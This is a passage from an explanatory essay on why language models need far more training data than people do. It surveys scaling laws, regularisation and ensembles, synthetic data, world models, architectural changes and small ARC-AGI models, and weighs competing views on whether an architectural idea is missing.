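The DeepSeek figures in the last column are long extrapolations, because Kaplan and colleagues trained on at most 23 billion tokens and their formula has no irreducible loss. Still, none of these savings comes near the 250,000-fold gap in words. In both formulas, the loss of an infinitely large model falls as a small power of the amount of data. Adding parameters can lower a model's loss to that of an infinitely large model trained on the same data, but no further.

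A bigger problem is that nobody fitted either formula to anything like a brain. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that encounters 130 million tokens gets one token for every 750,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula fits badly for the five runs with the least data for their size, which all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with a similar amount of compute, and nobody knows why. The researchers left the five runs out of their main fit. Including them raised the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45. With the higher exponent, infinite size would give a smaller saving, of about 6 times.

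Kaplan's formula fails in a similar place. It fits very well except for runs on about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the text takes only 40 updates and the model soon starts to overfit. An overfitting model learns accidental details of the training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Developers limit this with regularisation techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. Kaplan and colleagues used the same regularisation for every run, so their largest models may have done badly on small datasets because of poor settings.

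Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this directly. They limited the data to 200 million tokens of web text, about one and a half times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, and put no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes for each size. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay, and with it the loss fell steadily as size increased:

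L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters

The exponent of 1.02 is three times Chinchilla's, so enlarging the model helps sooner but also stops helping sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 of the 3.43 that an infinitely large model would reach. A language model of ordinary design, trained on as many words as a child gets, would therefore gain almost nothing from growing to the size of a brain. This is the best evidence against size as the explanation for the gap, and it doesn't depend on either of the older formulas. However, Kim and colleagues tested only four sizes, so they couldn't have seen a change that happens only in far larger models.

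### The catapulting hypothesis

In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (April 2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests that current language models memorise their training data and pick up statistical shortcuts because gradual training leads them to the nearest solution that works. Gwern thinks a much larger network could move from that solution to one that generalises as people do.

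Gwern's main evidence is an effect called grokking. When researchers train a small network on a simple arithmetic problem, it quickly memorises the training examples but gets almost every new one wrong. If they keep training it with strong regularisation, it sometimes replaces the memorised answers with a general method and starts to get new examples right, long after it stopped making mistakes on the old ones. Gwern proposes doing something similar with a language model of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million carefully chosen words. The learning rate would rise and fall repeatedly, and each rise would throw the network out of its current solution (hence "catapulting").

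The hypothesis would explain why people forget most of what they read and still generalise well, whereas language models do nearly the opposite. It would also fit the long childhoods that large-brained animals tend to have, which would be odd if large networks simply learned faster. In Gwern's account, a large network needs little data but a great many successive updates.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. Gwern calls the proposal speculative and says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters. The proposed first step is to train small models on arithmetic and measure whether catapulting makes them improve faster on the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems, but the essay reports no results. Training compute alone wouldn't rule out the full experiment. Training a 100-trillion-parameter model on sixteen passes through a child's share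 of words would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what DeepSeek used, though the hardware would have to hold and update all those parameters.

A small experiment on a related effect gives some reason for doubt. Certain image networks get worse as they approach the size needed to memorise all their training data, then improve again as they grow larger. In *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025), Fraij and Dauncey looked for this second improvement in language models trained on about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare. They found no clear sign of it, even in models well past the size needed for memorising. However, they used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found far too low for large models trained on little data.

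### More learning from the same text

Developers had little reason to make full use of each page while fresh text was plentiful. The simplest way to get more from a text is to train on it again. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes through the same text lower the loss almost as much as a single pass through four times as much text. They adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing the numbers of parameters and tokens with smaller "effective" numbers that depend on the number of passes.

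Kim and colleagues found that repeating the same text too many times can make a model worse. When they trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, the loss fell for a while and then rose as the model overfitted. In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, extra passes never raise the loss, but they had also seen overfitting and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula. A developer with unlimited compute therefore can't make up for missing text just by repeating what there is.

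Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting in 2026. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes, their formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The last term is zero for a single pass. It grows with each further pass and with model size, and it shrinks as the amount of text grows. A larger model overfits more, so this interaction between size and data doesn't support the brain-size explanation.

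Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, noticed that under this formula, the best achievable loss with 100 million tokens of text falls until training compute reaches about 10¹⁹ FLOP and then, strangely, rises. They attributed the rise to using the same training settings for every model. After testing 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of passes through it, they fitted a rule that raises weight decay for larger models and more passes and lowers it for more text. The rule still gave nearly the best settings for a run with 16 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

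Compute can also go into an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each member starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order. Adding members usually reduces overfitting, whereas making a single model larger speeds it up. One explanation, from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text often contains several clues to the same answer. A single model tends to learn only one of them, while different members of an ensemble learn different ones.

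Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 they predicted for a single model of infinite size. With better settings and unlimited members, the loss would fall to 3.27. They then also enlarged the models in the ensemble, and estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with infinite compute. Tests with more text suggest that the saving would persist at larger scales.

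The finished system can run on little compute. Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit. They also trained existing models further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on 73 billion. This 17.5-fold reduction in data is the largest in their paper, but it is for one subject and the models had already learned a great deal from earlier training.

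Baron and colleagues got a similar improvement by combining their rule for training settings with ensembles. On 100 million tokens, the earlier method reached a loss of 3.35 at best. Theirs reached 3.27 with the same 10¹⁹ FLOP and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. Going from 3.35 to 3.20 raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent. The best result took about 30,000 times the compute that the Chinchilla rule would allot to 100 million tokens.

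### Synthetic text, automata and diffusion

Other researchers add new training material without collecting more text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues did this with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. Ordinary training teaches a model how the words within a document go together, but not how one document relates to another on the same subject. They first searched a text collection for pairs of similar documents, then trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other, which requires it to infer the idea they share. Finally, they used the model to write new documents based on the whole collection and mixed these into the training data.

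They tested this with models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The method worked better than repeating the text. At best, it gave about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that a model got from 20 times as much real text. If each doubling of the text adds equally to the score, that gain is equivalent to having about six times as much text. The model that wrote the documents had learned only from the same collection, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model's knowledge. A separate model did help to find the similar pairs, however.

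Before showing a language model any text, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it to predict patterns generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Lee and colleagues gave each of many automata a randomly chosen rule and discarded those whose patterns were too simple or too chaotic. To predict the remaining patterns well, the model has to infer a hidden rule from what it has seen so far and then apply it, a skill that is also useful for reading.

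Training first on about 160 million tokens of automata made later training on web text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. It helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. A model can therefore learn useful habits of inference from data that nobody has to collect. This supports the idea that a good starting point accounts for some of children's advantage, although the measured gain is small.

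Diffusion language models learn to restore passages in which some tokens are hidden, rather than to predict the next token. Different tokens are hidden each time, so the same passage provides many different exercises, which ought to make repeating training data more useful. Fraij and Dauncey also point to image generation, where one influential diffusion model went through its training pictures about 1,000 times.

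Results so far conflict. In Fraij and Dauncey's Shakespeare experiment, the best ordinary model had a loss of 6.58 bits per token after 18 passes. The best diffusion model, which was much wider, reached 7.08 after 31 passes, though this figure is only an upper limit on its true loss. Diffusion did better only when both kinds of model trained for 50 passes, long after the ordinary models had begun to overfit, and even then not at the smallest sizes. Prabhudesai and colleagues studied the same question in their 2025 paper *Diffusion beats autoregressive in data-constrained settings* ("autoregressive" models are ordinary next-token models). The Shakespeare collection is too small to settle the question, but the experiment shows that diffusion doesn't save data in every setting.

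### Practice inside a world model

An agent learning to act is limited by how many attempts it can make in the real environment. It can need fewer attempts if it learns a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to its actions, and uses the model to plan or practise. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns a world model of each game it plays. Before it acts, it tries out possible moves in the model and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. It also learns more from old games by revisiting them with its improved model. The agent gets about two hours of play in each of a standard set of 26 Atari games, a five-hundredth of what DeepMind's network had on Frostbite. It scored above the human benchmark on 15 of the 26. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores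 0 and the human benchmark 1.

The results vary enormously between games. The agent scored 112,000 on Crazy Climber, against 36,000 for humans, and 23,000 on Demon Attack, against 2,000. But it scored 100 on Private Eye, against nearly 70,000 for humans, and 2,000 on Seaquest, against 42,000. People still beat every deep-learning method in the comparison on nine of the games, including Frostbite, which Lake and colleagues chose in 2016 to show how slowly networks learn. The agent mostly wins at games of quick reactions with frequent rewards, and mostly loses at games that require exploring a large area or acting for a long time before scoring. People start with some idea of how such a game works, which a world model learned from two hours of play doesn't supply.

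Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned a simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised in the simulator instead of the real game. It was the first agent to find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, after learning only from recordings. It did much better than earlier agents that had imitated 100 times as much recorded play. Recordings usually show the screen but not which buttons the player pressed. Dreamer 4 needed button presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours to learn most of what it could about the effects of actions. If this carries over to other settings, ordinary video could supply much of the data for learning how the world works. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, all of it in a single game.

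Byrnes objects to counting only real experience in such comparisons. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. Suppose someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest in its own model of the game. Byrnes says he would still care about the 40 million, because that is how much practice it took. He adds that a person who replays a chess game in his head isn't paying attention to anything else. Imagined practice therefore takes time away from new experiences, and a person can't fit millions of imagined games into a childhood.

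He is right if the question is whether machines learn as people do, but imagined practice hardly matters to whether developers can get enough data, because it takes only compute. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly people can practise in their heads. One of Byrnes's critics thinks unconscious simulation might run far faster than real life, which would mean that people also get a great deal of hidden practice. Byrnes doubts it, and nobody has measured the speed.

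World models haven't closed the gap in driving. Waymo and Tesla train their systems inside learned simulators, yet still use vastly more driving than a person learning to drive. Language models mostly train without a separate world model, because running a program or checking a proof takes less computation than predicting the result. A learned model would help more where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in running a business. Developers already use learned models this way in narrow areas, such as having a model play a customer, but nobody has shown a world model nearly as broad as a language model.

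### What the savings add up to

The table lists the savings for language models. It excludes the savings from world models because those apply to learning by trial and reward.

| Change | Data saved | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing DeepSeek's model with a compute-optimal one | Up to 11 times | Lower, but the model costs more to run |
| Unlimited parameters | 7 times | Unlimited |
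| Repeating the text | Up to 5 times | Grows with each pass |
| Strong regularisation and ensembles | 5 times | Many times higher |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 6 times | Higher |
| Starting with cellular automata | About 1.5 times | Lower |

Multiplying all of these gains together greatly overstates how much data they could save. The product is a factor of about 17,000, which would shrink the 250,000-fold gap in words to about 14-fold. But Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving already assumes models of unlimited size, so the row for unlimited parameters counts much of the same gain again. Repetition helps less when a model is very large, because large models overfit sooner. Synthetic documents and ensembles may both work by bringing out clues that a single model misses, in which case using both would add little.

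A more cautious estimate includes only repetition and Kim and colleagues' methods, which they did combine. Those two rows give a factor of about 25 and leave a gap of 10,000. The actual gap could be anywhere between 14 and 10,000, since nobody has tried all the methods together and most of the experiments used less than a thousandth of the text used to train a leading model.

There is little sign that developers have been moving towards the lower end of that range. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks models improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. As evidence, he cites Epoch AI's finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training methods that way, so they wouldn't catch up so quickly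 if methods were the main source of progress. His argument is suggestive at best, since methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

Even modest savings in data would ease a shortage of text. The estimate of 400 trillion usable tokens already allows for repetition, and a further fivefold saving would make those tokens equivalent to about 2,000 trillion. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, that would postpone the shortage by less than two years. Adding the full sixfold gain from synthetic documents would postpone it by about two more years.

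Most of these methods save data by using more compute, which suits developers whose supply of chips is growing faster than the supply of text. People seem to use less of both. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain uses about a tenth as much compute in 30 years as DeepSeek's training took. Lee and colleagues' automata saved both data and compute, and Baron and colleagues' better settings lowered the loss with the same compute, but these gains are among the smallest.

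## Does the gap show that an architectural idea is missing?

People learn from little data and current networks don't. Many researchers conclude from this gap in sample efficiency that the networks must lack something people have. That is hard to deny, but architecture is only one of at least six differences between people and language models that could contribute to the gap.

| Possible difference | People compared with language models |
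|---|---|
| Architecture | The circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model |
| Inductive bias | Babies seem to expect objects to persist and events to have causes |
| Training objective or reward | Hunger, pain, company and curiosity drive people's learning, while a language model mostly learns to predict the next token |
| Learning rule | The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation |
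| Data | People see, touch and act, and can look for whatever they don't yet know |
| Size | The brain has very roughly 15 to 30 times as many synapses as the largest models are thought to have parameters |

The explanations in the table overlap. Convolution, for example, is an architectural feature that supplies an inductive bias. Two of the explanations seem weak. One is size, because Kim and colleagues found that an ordinary language model trained on as many words as a child gets would gain almost nothing from being as large as a brain. The other is the volume of sensory data, because people born blind learn just as well. Most of the other explanations remain possible.

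If one learner needs more examples than another, that alone doesn't show whether it had a worse starting point or a worse way of learning. Suppose a learner has to find one rule among about a trillion (2⁴⁰) equally plausible ones, and each example rules out half of those that are left. It needs 40 examples. A second learner starts with only 16 plausible rules, perhaps because of its wiring, earlier learning or drives that made it pay attention to the right things, and needs four. But a learner with the same 16 rules that extracts only a tenth of the information in each example would also need 40.

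In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) treat data inefficiency as ultimately a matter of inductive bias. Such a bias can come from architecture, reward or previous training, so this narrows down what is missing less than it seems to.

### Five proposals for what is missing

Marcus thinks that networks lack symbol manipulation, the ability to store a rule with variables, such as his definition of a *schmister*, and apply it to anything that fits. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a program that handles explicit rules. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, similarly wants to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and probabilistic inference, in a machine that starts with a simple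 model of the world and learns by interacting with it. In a competition on infant common sense, an MIT group's system that mixed probabilistic and neural methods succeeded on 98 per cent of the tasks. The tasks were very simple, though, and models of this kind are slow and laborious to build.

Before he left Meta, Yann LeCun said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). The news site Transformer describes his alternative in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. A language model learns to predict raw data, such as the exact next word. In LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one part of the network compresses what it observes into an abstract summary. Another part predicts the summary of whatever is hidden or comes next, and training reduces the error in that prediction. The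 network can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A robot using one version of the design followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this to world models that work across many domains. Despite its name, JEPA changes what the network has to predict more than it changes the network's architecture.

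Sutskever complains that models generalise much worse than people do. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He won't describe the learning principle he has in mind, so nobody can place it in the table.

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a different kind of algorithm from current AI. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he accepted that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with everything Waymo's cars have driven. But he argued that no known general algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after a childhood's worth of varied experience. If one existed, he said, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He listed several differences he thinks matter: brains learn continually, they plan with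 a world model, their circuits don't resemble transformer layers, and they don't learn by "true" imitation, the way a language model does when training pushes it directly towards someone else's words.

Adam Marblestone, who has written about how neuroscience might inform AI, thinks reward matters more. He suggests that the genome specifies a set of innate reward functions, such as hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity, and that these help the brain learn more from its experience. Results from video games give this some support. Agent57, a DeepMind system that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in an Atari collection. These included Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring anything. The result shows that a better reward can help a system succeed at some tasks it would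 otherwise fail, though Agent57 did not learn quickly by human standards. Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap.

All five think that scaling alone won't produce a learner like a person, but each gives a different explanation, and only Marcus's and Byrnes's are clearly about architecture. If the gap showed that one idea was missing, people who have studied it for years would probably agree more about what that idea was.

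### Three arguments that nothing exotic is missing

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Transformer describes one such attempt from the 1970s, in which researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out everything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. Sutton's lesson is a good reason to be wary of Marcus's and Tenenbaum's plans, but it isn't an argument against new general methods. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of current language models, was a new and general architectural idea.

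The LessWrong post under which Byrnes commented considers the possible causes one at a time and concludes that familiar components can explain most of the gap. Much of its case concerns prior experience, model size and world models, but it also covers the learning rule. The author agrees that the brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation, which requires separate forward and backward phases and tightly coordinated updates across many layers. But the alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed are designed for slow, noisy, local hardware. Many of them have to run the network several times before each update, and none has matched backpropagation on leading AI tasks. This is decent evidence against the rules people have tried, but it can't exclude one that nobody has thought of.

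The author and Byrnes disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The author concedes that "a few algorithmic ideas" are still missing, especially a way to train a world model that transfers to new situations. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's car computer. The disagreement is partly about whether to call a general world model a missing idea or a familiar component that nobody has yet made work. Another commenter points out that the transformer's components had existed for 20 years before anyone combined them. So even if every component is familiar, finding the right combination could take a long time.

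Griffiths and colleagues make the most specific argument of the three. They think ordinary networks can acquire human-like biases through meta-learning, or learning to learn, which works roughly like this:

1. Researchers write a program that generates a great many small learning problems of one kind, such as working out an invented grammar from a few sentences.
2. The network sees a few examples from one problem and makes predictions about new cases.
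3. Training adjusts the parameters to make those predictions better, then moves on to the next problem.
4. After enough problems, the parameters reflect what the problems have in common, and the network can learn a new one of the same kind from a few examples.

Networks trained in this way have learned formal languages from small samples and have combined familiar words in new ways much as people do, making some of the same mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues regard in-context learning as a form of the same thing, because a model that predicts text has to adapt to each new document. They conclude that a pretrained network can have quite different biases from an untrained network with the same architecture. Lake co-wrote this paper, although in 2016 he and his colleagues had used the Frostbite results to argue that machines needed "start-up software".

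Their argument shows that a missing bias need not mean a missing architecture, because two networks with identical wiring can have different biases. It is less convincing as a way to close the gap, because someone has to write the program in step 1. Researchers can do that for grammars because they already know what a grammar is, but nobody knows how to generate problems that would teach everything a baby seems to expect about objects and people. Pretraining avoids this difficulty by using human text, but learning the biases that way takes trillions of tokens. Griffiths and colleagues also accept that networks still combine concepts less reliably than people, although they say the difference is smaller than ever.

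### Has an architecture ever changed the slope of a scaling law?

Researchers can test the role of architecture more directly by changing it, keeping everything else the same and measuring how the scaling law changes. An architecture that improves the law's exponent is more valuable than one that only divides the required compute by a constant, because the factor by which it reduces compute grows with scale.

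Kaplan and colleagues found that many changes to a network's design make almost no difference. At a fixed number of parameters, a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But those networks were all transformers, the architecture behind nearly every current language model. Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. The most popular kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A transformer's attention layers can use every earlier token directly, so it doesn't need to fit the past into such a summary.

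Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds on the same web text. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The table gives the fitted exponents and what each implies.

| Network | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
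| Transformer with modern components | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

These multiples are far higher than the 49 to 91 times in the Chinchilla fits, partly because the text and tokenization were different, so comparing the rows is more informative than the values themselves. The LSTM has a clearly shallower slope. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

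The new architecture also saved data. Gundlach and colleagues trained every network on 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of text grew roughly with the square root of compute. A 29-fold saving in compute therefore means using about a fifth as much text. They estimate a saving of about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, which would mean using about a ninth as much text.

This is the best evidence that an architectural idea can do what the missing-idea version of the resource argument requires, but the experiment was small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The researchers also had little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide them, so better settings might narrow the difference. Some independent support comes from a 2023 study by Tay and colleagues, cited in *Coupled Scaling* (2026), in which the scaling curves of language models depended on architecture and the ranking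 of architectures changed with size.

Researchers usually test new ideas on small models first. If the ranking of architectures changes with scale, they could discard a better one because its advantage appears only at a scale they never tried. For example, if we extend Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines downwards, they cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM would look better, though this crossing point is far outside the range they measured.

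### Where the efficiency gains came from

The same experiments change how we should read estimates of algorithmic progress. By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested some of that period's improvements on small models, they found less than a tenfold gain in total, and most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain each. This is a reason to doubt that the 22,000-fold gain came from hundreds of small improvements adding up.

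They then extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, where replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain and switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data accounts for another 3.7-fold. Everything else they counted contributes about 2.6-fold, for a total of 3,360-fold. On this account, most of the progress came from one architecture whose advantage grew as companies used more compute. The total is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and Chinchilla changes together account for most of the gain in every case.

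This matters for forecasts that multiply growth in compute by a yearly gain from algorithms, as the estimates for a 2030 training run did. If the gain from algorithms comes from using more compute, the two are not independent. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that, like DeepSeek's, use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. A high rate of past progress relative to an old architecture therefore doesn't imply any progress relative to the current one.

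Since 2019, better data seems to have contributed more than better models, at least in small experiments. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined published training recipes and public text collections from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute. The later collections draw on far more of the web and filter it much more carefully, in one case with a program trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

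All the recipes in that experiment were transformers, so it is weak evidence about what a new architecture could do. The researchers also warn that careful filtering helps small models most, and that many changes to models were valuable because they made huge training runs possible. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly concludes from the wider evidence that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data and a handful of changes whose benefits grow with scale. If so, the field has had one very important architectural change in about a decade, which is some reason to think another is possible but also a reason to doubt it will come soon.

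### Other ways to change the slope

A shallow slope doesn't prove the architecture is at fault, because other changes can steepen it. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) varied only the learning rule in a simplified regression problem. Ordinary gradient descent gave an exponent of about 0.12 for model size, and a more sophisticated method called natural gradient gave about 0.31. Halving the error would take about 320 times as many parameters with gradient descent and about nine times as many with natural gradient. Ramani and Jain don't know whether this carries over to large language models. It may not, because Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in slope between two common learning rules for transformers.

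Changing the data can also affect the exponent. In image recognition, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports a strong effect from switching to a different dataset or adding noise to the pictures. So the factors in at least three rows of the table at the start of this section can affect the slope in some setting.

Two physicists who worked on the superposition theory think that the slope of current models hardly depends on any of this. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the loss of a transformer always has the form

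L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where D is the number of training tokens, m the width of the network and ℓ the number of layers. L₀ is the irreducible loss. Details of architecture and data change the coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ, but the exponents stay the same. The exponent of one third for data comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident, softmax makes further improvement slower in a way that hardly depends on what the model is learning. At the best shape, the loss from limited size also falls with the cube root of the number of parameters.

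The formula, proposed as a hypothesis, fits the Chinchilla runs and two other families of models well. It is hard to reconcile with the LSTM results, since LSTMs use softmax to predict tokens too. Perhaps Gundlach and colleagues' networks were too small for the formula to apply.

If Liu and Gore are right, better architectures can still save a lot of data. Halving c_D would let a model reach the same loss with an eighth of the text. To match DeepSeek's model with 250,000 times less text, researchers would have to make c_D about 63 times smaller, which sounds more achievable than 250,000-fold but is still enormous. The alternative is to get around the fixed exponents, which would mean changing something as basic as softmax. Liu and Gore hope that studying the current exponents will reveal how to get better ones.

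### What built-in structure buys

When engineers know the structure of a problem exactly, building it in can help a great deal. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Some of their networks had to learn this symmetry from examples, while others had it built into their architecture to different degrees. The more symmetry a network had built in, the faster its error fell as compute increased, so its lead grew with scale. Training an ordinary network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't give the same benefit.

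This is a counterexample to a strong reading of Sutton's lesson, which says that large enough networks always catch up. But the symmetry of molecules is a law of physics that fits in one line, and nobody has a similar law for planning a project or understanding a joke.

The ARC-AGI puzzles fall in between. People designed them around a few simple ideas about objects, shapes and counting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has noted that some recent networks are extremely small for their scores. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which improves its draft answer by repeatedly feeding it back through the same network. It is called tiny because it has about 7 million parameters, though a developer who writes as mvakde objects that it also trains at least 100 million more to represent individual puzzles.

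Several of these systems have novel architectures, but closer tests have mostly traced their success to other causes. That success had looked like evidence that an architectural idea was missing. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examines another of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. It reports that the hierarchy that gives the model its name made little difference compared with a transformer of similar size. A procedure for repeatedly refining answers, which had received much less attention, mattered far more.

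mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes an ordinary small transformer that matched the Tiny Recursive Model without any recursion. It trained for an hour and a half on a gaming chip. Two additions were responsible for much of its score: a position code that gives the row and column of each cell and which grid it belongs to, and a separate set of parameters to represent each puzzle. Without either one, the score fell from 44 to 24 per cent.

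In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant took the same approach further. Its *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for layout, and the model also uses each cell's coordinates. Cognizant made more training puzzles by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and enlarging the grids. Training the model to predict four tokens at a time instead of one raised its score from about 70 to 76 per cent.

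Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. At the chip's top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is around a millionth of the compute used for DeepSeek's largest model. Cognizant reported these figures itself, based on the public puzzles. The training data included those puzzles' worked examples but not the answers to their test grids.

These models cost little to train, but they need far more examples than people do. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model is usually trained with about 750,000 updates of 768 examples each, or about 576 million examples. Nearly all of these are altered copies of a much smaller set of puzzles. Using so many makes sense for a developer because the copies cost almost nothing, but a person who solves an ARC puzzle looks at two to six examples.

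The gains also don't carry over well, even to harder puzzles of the same kind. Cognizant's model scored about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, against 76 on the first version, and mvakde's fell from 44 to 7. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a general model, fell only from 96 to 84.6. The small models can't do anything outside the puzzles, because a network with 14 tokens for coloured grids can't read a sentence. Their designers supplied knowledge about grids that a general learner would have to find for itself. These results show that a suitable bias can replace an enormous amount of compute on one narrow task, but not how to find a bias that suits everything people do.

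### The same premise, opposite forecasts

People who agree that an idea is missing can still draw opposite conclusions about the future. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need only "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch. If he is right, hardware would hardly slow anyone down once somebody had the idea, and very capable AI could arrive suddenly. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that human-level AI isn't close at all, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

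When the LessWrong post called these conclusions nearly opposite, Byrnes replied that they sounded "very compatible" to him. They are compatible as claims about the present, since both writers believe that current methods lack something fundamental. A forecast also requires estimates of how long the missing idea will take to find and how much compute it will need afterwards, and the gap in sample efficiency doesn't provide either.

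Byrnes bases his hardware estimate mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly on sample efficiency. The estimate depends on that amount being low. A good gaming chip can do roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so it would need over 300 years to do the 10²⁴ FLOP that Carlsmith gives as his central estimate for a human lifetime. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP per second, the bottom of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, the same chip would need about three years. The LessWrong post predicts that training will take at least a thousand times more compute than the best gaming chip can offer, because most known ways of saving data use extra compute.

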